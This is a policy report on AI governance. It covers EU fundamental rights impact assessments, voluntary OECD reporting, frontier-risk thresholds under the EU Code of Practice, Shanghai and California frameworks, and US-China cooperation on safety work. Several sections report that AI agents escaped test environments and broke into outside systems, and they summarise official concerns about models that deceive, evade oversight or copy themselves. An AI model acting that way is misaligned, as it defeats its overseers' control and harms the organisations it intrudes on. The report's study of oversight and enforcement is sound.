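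The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with advice from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, following the list in Article 27 of the AI Act. An organisation using an AI system describes how, when and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is looking for organisations to test the draft on their own systems.

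The postponement of the high-risk rules also moved the start of this duty to 2 December 2027. The Commission did not publish even a draft until more than three months after the original date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so organisations should not count on another delay if preparations run late again.

| | HUDERIA | OECD questionnaire | Article 27 template |
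|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Any organisation that chooses to | Eligible AI companies that choose to | Public bodies and some companies, by law |
| What it covers | One AI system in its setting | Mostly the whole organisation | One use of a high-risk system |
| Who receives the answers | Whoever the organisation chooses | The public | The market surveillance authority |
| Who can check them | Nobody, unless national law says so | Nobody has a duty to | The authority |

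HUDERIA and the template overlap a good deal, and one of HUDERIA's stated aims is to be compatible with the EU assessment. An agency that had worked through the welfare example would have most of the information needed for the template. The OECD questionnaire would help it much less, because it covers how a software company manages risk and does not describe what happens to a family when one agency stops its rent support.

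The same problem could weaken Article 27. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, an organisation may in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. A provider that sells the fraud model to ten agencies may not know that only one of them stops payments during an investigation. All the evictions result from that agency's decision to stop payments, and a copied assessment would leave them out.

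The duty to assess doesn't specify how to judge severity. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers with EU funding, is more specific than HUDERIA, though it is not official guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the note's method as rating likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Averaging can hide a serious harm. If the fraud system does very serious harm to equality (4) and slight harm to three other rights (1 each), the average is 1.75, which looks harmless.

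ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wanted a public consultation on the template, and one is now under way. It also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or to get help. A small council may not have anyone with that expertise, and the automated version of the form that the Commission plans to offer will not provide it.

### How much an unaudited answer is worth

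Suppose 100 companies use AI agents, 60 of them test the agents properly, and all 60 tick a box to say so. If 20 of the other 40 also tick it, a customer who sees a tick can be 75% sure that the company tests its agents properly, up from 60% before seeing it. If the threat of an audit cut the false ticks to two, the customer could be 97% sure.

The 20 empty boxes are more informative, because a company has little reason to hide good work. In this example, no company that left the box empty does proper testing. By the same logic, the six organisations that have agents but reported no specific way of identifying the risks may reveal more than the 20 that reported one, although some of the six may just have answered carelessly.

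Participation is voluntary, so a company that would leave much of the form blank can decline to report at all. The 31 reports therefore can't show how common a practice is among AI companies. They probably give too favourable a picture, because companies that are proud of their risk management have more reason to take part.

The questionnaire still does some good. Companies told the OECD that filling it in had brought them internal benefits, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This is plausible, since the security, legal and research teams have to agree on one account of what the company does. Smaller firms can copy ideas from larger ones. Public answers also give journalists, customers and former employees specific claims to contradict, and a company that made a false statement to win customers could be sued.

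*From black box AI to operational AI transparency*, an article on the OECD's site, argues that voluntary frameworks can become reference points over time, as happened with the organisations that coordinate the internet. But a company that ignores the internet's protocols cannot connect, while one that gives the OECD a vague answer loses almost nothing. The OECD has largely solved the problem of agreeing on one set of questions, but not that of getting companies to answer them honestly.

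Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification of the answers. Even a few checks could help. If the OECD checked three reports in 31 at random, a company that exaggerated would have about a 10% chance of being checked each round. But companies might respond by leaving, and there are signs that they would resist. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations in the first round, they heard objections to their idea of ranking or scoring the reports. The OECD wants more companies to join and also wants their answers to be comparable. Audits would probably make the answers more comparable but discourage companies from joining.

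Organisations cannot opt out of a law, but someone still has to check that they comply. Organisations will carry out their own Article 27 assessments, and the authorities that receive these may have thousands to read. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports a similar complaint about the Act's rules for the most capable models. Signatories to an open letter to EU leaders argue that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission has at least begun to question companies itself, and in November 2026 asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments.

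## Frontier AI risk: common steps without common thresholds

Governments now largely agree on the steps a developer should take to assess the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They have not agreed on how much risk is too much, although 27 of them and the EU set out to do so in May 2024.

### What companies and ministers promised in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit produced two agreements about thresholds. In the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks (TechRepublic, *AI Seoul Summit*). The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In its framework, each company would set its own thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless the company reduced it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks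 below those thresholds.

The next day, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) described two ways an AI system's abilities could pose severe risks: it could help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining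 severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The ministers had given themselves less than nine months to work on common thresholds, but the statement that came out of the Paris summit in February 2025 set none. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the statement, which was on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not. Britain's government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI and also contained no common thresholds.

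The companies kept their promise better, though not uniformly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) assesses eight developers against the EU's Code of Practice. It lists a published framework for each of the five American-owned developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, although Z.ai had signed the commitments in Seoul.

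By September 2026 governments were discussing thresholds again, because AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway and South Africa, issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly asking UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. On the same day, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, although it had signed the Seoul statement under his predecessor.

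So the thresholds had no agreed value more than two years after Seoul. Sharing assessment steps, like sharing a test protocol, places little burden on developers, but a common threshold is closer to a promise of restraint because it may require one developer to stop while a rival outside the agreement continues.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The EU has written the steps down in the most detail. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that come with such models. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Independent experts wrote it in nine months, under a quarter of the time SC 42 spent on ISO/IEC 42001. Governments did not negotiate the text clause by clause, which must have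 saved time. The Commission and a board of EU member states later confirmed that it was adequate. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, suggested that it could shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

First, the developer identifies the systemic risks. It must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It adds any others it finds through incident records, its own tests or information from outside bodies. These bodies may include the Network if the EU's AI Office endorses it for this purpose.

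The developer then writes scenarios for each risk. In one, a criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and shuts down 30 hospitals until they pay.

Next it evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods, including some open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities. The Code's examples include red teaming and human uplift studies, both of which the Network's guidance leaves out.

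The fourth step is to model the risk and estimate its probability and severity. Suppose criminal groups make 20 serious attempts on hospitals a year, and 2% succeed now but 5% would succeed with the AI model's help. The expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.4 to 1 a year, or three more every five years. The Code also permits much vaguer estimates, such as a risk score of "moderate".

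The developer compares the result with its acceptance criteria, which it has to write and justify itself. For each compulsory risk, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Code also requires an "appropriate" safety margin for errors, such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, but gives no figure. Suppose the top tier begins when a model can break into half of a set of realistic test networks without help, and this model manages 42%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the developer treats the score as 47% and goes ahead, but with a margin of 10 it treats the score as 52% and has to stop.

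The estimate of three extra attacks every five years may not affect this decision. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that developers have usually compared test scores with capability thresholds instead of estimating the actual risk. The Code improves on this by requiring a risk estimate, but it allows tiers to depend on capabilities alone, so a developer could pass on its test scores despite a poor risk estimate.

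If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and go through the steps again. If the risk is acceptable, the developer sends the AI Office a report before release, and the public gets only summaries of it. The report explains why the risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It also includes all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a forecast of how the developer will improve its models over the next six months.

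These duties are much heavier than those the OECD's questionnaire imposes, but the developer still chooses how much risk to accept. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept. Under the Code, the developer's managers make that decision for everyone their model might harm, although the AI Office can challenge their reasons. The beef hormone ruling, by contrast, left the choice to governments.

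### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews (2025) had reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argues in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that offer models in the EU must comply with the Act even if they don't sign the Code, but they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

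Who signed matters more than how many did, since the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the most advanced models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to raise it or add other criteria.

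That figure is a threshold shared by every EU country, but it only determines which developers have to assess risk. Lawmakers can agree on such a number fairly easily because it measures an input, and a developer that exceeds it has to do more paperwork and testing but does not have to stop.

### What enforcement has tested so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes informal talks with developers, called "technical compliance dialogues", as the preferred first tool.

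The Office soon went beyond talks and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of the requests concerned missing summaries of training data, judging by Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A separate set dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

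Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews article cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office then sent formal requests covering, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

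Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think that a model still in testing falls outside it. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official thought had happened with Hugging Face.

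Both companies have signed the Code, which covers earlier stages of development than the Act does on the lawyers' reading. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. However, during development they need only run lighter tests at points they choose, with one full assessment before the model goes on sale. A model that escapes halfway through its development may therefore never have had a full assessment. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission can hold a company to this part of a voluntary code if the Act turns out not to apply.

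Formal proceedings may settle some of this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission was planning to open cases against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

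Such a case would be about whether the companies carried out the steps properly. The Commission has not yet brought a case arguing that a company carried out every step properly and still accepted too much risk. That would be much harder to win, because the Commission has not published an acceptable level of risk to compare with the company's own.

### Red lines in Shanghai, publication in California

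A Chinese framework goes further than the EU's Code in defining when developers should stop. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Its steps are close to the Code's: identify risks, set thresholds, analyse, evaluate, mitigate and govern. Its thresholds are red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model may be getting near one. Developers can deploy a model normally if it has crossed neither line, need stronger safeguards if it has crossed a yellow line, and should suspend deployment or development if it has crossed a red line.

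The laboratory then applied the framework to a range of Chinese and American models and found in 2025 that none had crossed a red line. Models have improved a great deal since then. The red lines are mostly described in words, so two teams could disagree about whether a model had crossed one. The framework is also voluntary, so it shows what some Chinese experts consider intolerable, not what the Chinese government would enforce.

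California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes almost the opposite approach. It defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets its thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. The law does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident.

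| | EU Code of Practice | Shanghai framework | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | Companies that sign | Developers that choose to | Large frontier developers, by law |
| Who decides when to stop | Each company | The framework proposes red lines | Each company |
| What has a fixed number | Training computation that triggers duties | Some early-warning test scores | Training computation, company revenue and size of the harm |
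| Who can check | The AI Office | Nobody has a duty to | State authorities |

A developer could use one assessment for all three documents, since each calls for identified risks, tests and thresholds. They agree on these steps despite coming from places with very different politics. But a model could pass in Europe and California under its developer's own thresholds and still cross a red line in Shanghai.

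### One estimate, opposite decisions

Suppose two governments ask the same experts about a new model. The experts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody will use it to cause an event that kills 10,000 people, which comes to 10 expected deaths a year. Both governments accept this estimate. The first bans the model because it tolerates at most 1 expected death a year from any one model, while the second tolerates up to 100 and approves it.

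Neither government has made a mistake, and a better test would not make them agree. The second may expect the model to save more lives in its hospitals than it puts at risk, and the developer may be based there. If the deaths fell evenly across the world, a country with 4% of the world's population would expect 0.4 deaths a year among its own people. A government that counts only its own citizens could therefore meet even the stricter limit, although 96% of the expected deaths would be in other countries, whose people have no say in its decision.

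In practice, the experts would not agree on 10 either. They would have to build the estimate from several uncertain steps:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a capable group tries in a given year | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that the model supplies the help it lacked | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that the attack then kills 10,000 people | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Combined chance per year | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 125 |
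| Expected deaths per year | 0.8 | 10 | 80 |

Experts who differ by a factor of four or five on each step differ by a factor of 100 on the result. With the low estimates, even the first government would approve the model. A developer that wants approval can get it by choosing the low estimate at each step, and nobody could call any single choice absurd.

Governments can also disagree about which estimate to use. Suppose a third government tolerates 20 expected deaths a year. If it uses the middle estimate of 10, it approves the model. If it treats the three columns as equally likely and averages them, it gets about 30 and refuses. A cautious government would use the highest estimate, 80. These governments share the same steps, evidence and table but disagree about method. The Code invokes the precautionary principle where data are poor, but leaves each company to work out what that means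 for the choice of estimate.

In CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called percentages for the risk of human extinction misleading and closer to a "gut vibe check" than to a measurement. He has a point about the first row of the table, since nobody has good data on how many groups would try. But a developer that calls the same risk "moderate" is also guessing, and readers can't see which step of the estimate they disagree with.

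The second row is different because researchers can test whether a model gives people help they could not get elsewhere. If tests narrowed its range from 10–40% to 16–24%, the spread in the final estimate would shrink from 100-fold to about 38-fold, which is a fair measure of what the government institutes' tests can contribute. The first row depends partly on intelligence about terrorist groups, which governments share reluctantly even with allies.

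### Two scientific panels

Two international bodies collect evidence on such questions. The older, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations back it, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

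The report summarises research on what AI models can do, how they could cause harm and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. The second edition noted, for example, that several developers had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to make biological weapons. This finding is directly relevant to the second row of the table, but it doesn't include a percentage or settle whether any percentage would be too high.

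The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as delegates. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 by the same consensus resolution that set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is to write a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary, with the first timed for the July 2026 meeting in Geneva. It has a broader mandate from governments than the International AI Safety Report, though the United States, where most frontier developers are based, voted against its membership.

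So many states probably accept these bodies because the bodies stay out of policy choices. China can endorse a chapter on biological risk without accepting anyone else's limit. If either panel recommended a threshold, governments would start arguing over who sits on the panel, as they did over the vote on beef hormones.

The panels are also less independent of each other than one would expect from their number. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU's Code, sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office and, as Karadeglija reports, was due to address the UN Security Council in September 2026. This overlap makes the bodies more likely to describe risks in the same terms, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups of experts would be.

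### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called in September 2026 for a global "technology stability" body. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed it with G7 colleagues later that month. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Solomon described a board that would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do. The proposal is modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations to governments.

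Uuk reports that several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament have urged EU leaders to back the proposal, while the Commission hopes the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections will make a global agreement on AI more likely. But the board does not exist yet. On 3 December Solomon said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly", but did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

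As Solomon describes it, the board would mostly work on the second row of the table, testing models and giving governments an estimate that didn't come from the developer. That would help, especially in the many countries with no testing institute. Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability* reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, warned G20 finance officials that many jurisdictions have no procedures for managing the release of frontier models. But even with the board's estimate, the government that tolerates 1 expected death and the one that tolerates 100 would make opposite decisions.

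Finance does have a common threshold. Under the Basel rules, which bank supervisors from the main financial centres agreed in 2010, banks must hold high-quality capital worth at least 4.5% of their assets, weighted by risk. Large banks could calculate the weights with their own models. When supervisors gave banks the same hypothetical loans to assess, they found that differences between the models could move a bank's reported capital ratio by as much as two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%. The supervisors later limited how far a bank's own models could lower its capital requirement. Frontier AI has no record comparable to banks' centuries of loan losses, so it would be much easier for developers to get round a common limit on AI risk through their risk estimates.

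A threshold that triggers talks rather than a ban might work better. The countries behind the UN statement wanted states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. The two governments in the example could agree to hold talks whenever an estimate exceeds 1 expected death a year. The stricter government would ban such a model anyway, and the more lenient one would only have to spend time on the talks. They would still have to decide whose estimate counts, but the decision would matter much less, so they would have less reason to distort the estimates.

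This too depends on early access to American models, which Britain lost for a time in September 2026. A board without the United States would have to rely on what American developers chose to show it, or wait until their models went on sale.

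## The United States and China: which technical work rivals can share

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, so a test method or warning system that leaves out either country misses much of the risk. But they are rivals, and each may reject a useful arrangement because it would also benefit the other. In the payoff table for protocols A and B, a government that counted more than two-thirds of its rival's gain as its own loss would refuse the protocol it liked less. Some of what makes a safety test good also makes a model stronger, so sharing it can also do direct harm.

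### Four dangers and four kinds of work

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four dangers of joint work. It could make the strongest models everywhere more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer but also more useful. Joint work could also help the rival more, which worries whichever country is ahead. It could expose secrets, because estimating how much damage AI hackers would do to a country's networks requires knowing where those networks are weak. Finally, it could allow sabotage if one side hides a backdoor in jointly written software.

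They assess four kinds of work for these dangers. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including standards. Infrastructure is shared software and computers for safety research. Evaluations are tests of models and the methods behind those tests.

| | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens the way to sabotage |
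|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it checks claims and does not improve models | Minimal: the parties can check only properties that both already know | Minimal to moderate: it may require details of chips | Minimal to moderate: a hidden backdoor could fake compliance |
| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the parties can stick to what both know | Minimal: the parties can avoid sensitive subjects | Minimal: nobody handles the other side's systems |
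| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: the same tools can help to build models | Minimal to moderate: the rival can use them too, though partners may notice | Moderate: it may reveal existing facilities | Moderate: a partner could tamper with it or misuse the computers |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: they involve techniques for drawing out abilities | Minimal to moderate: the rival can learn those techniques | Moderate: tests on weapons or hacking need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint tests may give access to models |

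Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could share verification research and protocols more easily than infrastructure and evaluations. They rate none of the dangers above moderate. The ratings are their own judgement, and they did not weigh the dangers against the benefits. Most of them work at Western universities and think tanks, so a Chinese team might have rated some dangers differently, such as the exposure of Chinese data centres to American inspectors.

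Several of the low ratings depend on the parties picking the harmless parts of a task. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed planes over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But research on verification is easier to share than verification itself. American and Chinese engineers could design a tamper-proof meter for AI chips without either country admitting the other's inspectors to a data centre. Using the meter might require admitting them, and they could then learn about the data centre's chips and security systems.

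In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, then argued for years about how to measure the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues use the experiment as an example of rivals working together on verification. It is a good example, but the two countries had agreed on the limit 14 years before they tested the measurements, and the United States and China have no such limit on AI for inspectors to check.

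Protocols look safest in the table partly because the four dangers leave out disputes over whose method is adopted. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge such disputes in their text, where they say that Chinese actors have used WTO rules as cover for making foreign companies in China follow ITU standards that favour Chinese companies, though they regard such misuse as the exception. The contest over the ITU's benchmarking standard shows that a protocol can cause a dispute even if it reveals no secrets.

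### Why a good test can teach a rival

Suppose an American institute tests whether a new model could break into a power company's network. With simple instructions, the model solves 20% of a set of realistic hacking tasks. After the institute spends three weeks improving the prompts, the tools and the way the model retries failed steps, the model solves 45%. If the two governments had agreed to talk whenever a model passed 40%, only the second result would lead to talks.

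A Chinese institute would need to know how the Americans got the 45% in order to check or compare it. But the method may work on other models too. If the American institute explained it, a Chinese developer whose own model solves 15% of the tasks might copy it and reach 35% without any new training, so sharing the details of a safety test could improve a rival's hacking tool.

Sharing methods for capability elicitation can help a rival improve its models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step." Researchers found that this made models much better at many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. Sharing test questions can also help a rival, since a developer who wants a model that is good at hacking can use them to measure progress.

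Even so, evaluations get their highest rating in the table for secrets, not elicitation. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, experts have to write down which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like, so the marking scheme is a partial guide to making the weapon.

Much of the general knowledge about testing is already public, including the Network's guidance on elicitation. The sensitive information is mostly the detailed method for a particular dangerous task. The two governments could therefore agree on how to report a test, including the number of attempts, the effort spent on elicitation and the margin of error. Each could then test its own models in private and share only the score.

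The weakness of this arrangement is that each side would have a reason not to try very hard. An institute that stopped after the simple instructions could truthfully report 20%. Verification research might solve part of the problem. Bucknall and colleagues describe work on audits whose results an outsider can check, and on secure computing environments that keep the test questions private. Such methods could prove that a particular test of a particular model produced 20%, but it is much harder to prove that nobody could have got a higher score from the model.

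Rivals could start with subjects where sharing a better test reveals little sensitive information, such as whether a model invents facts or treats ethnic groups differently. They could also help each other test models in different languages. The Network had to grade its Cantonese answers in Canada, partly because it has no Chinese member.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues take the case from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studied why countries help their enemies make nuclear weapons safer. They say the sharing was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental explosion that could start a war, and because the early devices were simple enough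 to explain without revealing anything sensitive about American weapons.

The Americans also did not need a promise in return, because a safer Soviet bomb reduced the danger to the United States even if the Soviet Union shared nothing. That makes such sharing easier than agreeing on a common test, which is useful only if both sides adopt it, and much easier than mutual restraint, which each side may be tempted to break.

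Few AI safety methods are as easy to share as a lock for a bomb, which does not make the bomb more powerful. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and perhaps a better weapon. Complex methods can also be harder to share. If a government found a simple way to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments, it could publish a two-page description without losing an advantage. If the method depended on reading signals inside a particular model, explaining it could reveal how the developer built that model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing techniques that reliably stop an AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided the techniques reveal nothing sensitive, but this condition may rule out the best ones.

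Scientists need less diplomacy to share technical work, because they publish it. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

### What the two countries' documents had in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in what governments and companies had written. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two members of the team then independently graded the overlap on each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

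| Grade | What it means | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Nearly all the material agrees | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting interested groups |
| Moderate | Some agreement, with important differences | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
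| Weak | Most of the evidence shows different views or priorities | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong grades are for subjects on which it costs little to agree. Hardly any government opposes reliable systems or consultation.

The two countries used the word "evaluation" for rather different things. In the American documents, an evaluation tested whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon than an internet search would. A benchmark from CAICT, the Chinese state institute that now leads the ITU testing project, grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content that a chatbot should not produce. A model that has the information needed to make nerve gas but refuses to give it could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one, because somebody might find a way around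 the refusal.

Siddiqui and colleagues rate the overlap on risk assessment as weak, which counts against the idea that rivals can easily share assessment methods. They discuss only the stronger overlaps in detail, so the reasons for the rating are unclear. The rating may also be out of date, because the Shanghai framework of July 2025, though voluntary, follows nearly the same steps as the EU's Code of Practice.

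The American half of the comparison is more out of date than the Chinese half. Nine executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dominated them. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. It had required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and this requirement accounted for much of the overlap on registration. Under an order Trump signed in June 2026, developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and compulsory licensing is expressly ruled out (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). China had a compulsory filing system for algorithms when Siddiqui and colleagues compared the two countries, so the overlap on registration has probably shrunk.

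Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis before Trump revoked the order, but added a forecast of what would continue under the new administration. They expected the United States to stay active in standards bodies, keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and remain willing to hold a few important talks with Beijing. All three predictions have held up well so far.

They recommend that the two governments discuss how to evaluate models for abilities relevant to national security, and that standards bodies limit themselves to the safety of commercial products. The first suggestion is in tension with the view of Bucknall and colleagues, who rate tests on weapons and hacking among the riskier things to share. But the two teams, which both include Saad Siddiqui, are close in practice, because governments can agree on which dangers a developer must test for, and even on a red line,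 without sharing their test questions.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. China treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier talks on climate change. In the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs its China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda and outcome. The Biden administration did not hold a second round.

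In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was worth stating but changed little, because neither government had shown any wish to let AI make that decision. Neither can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their next summit, in Washington in September, the leaders formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

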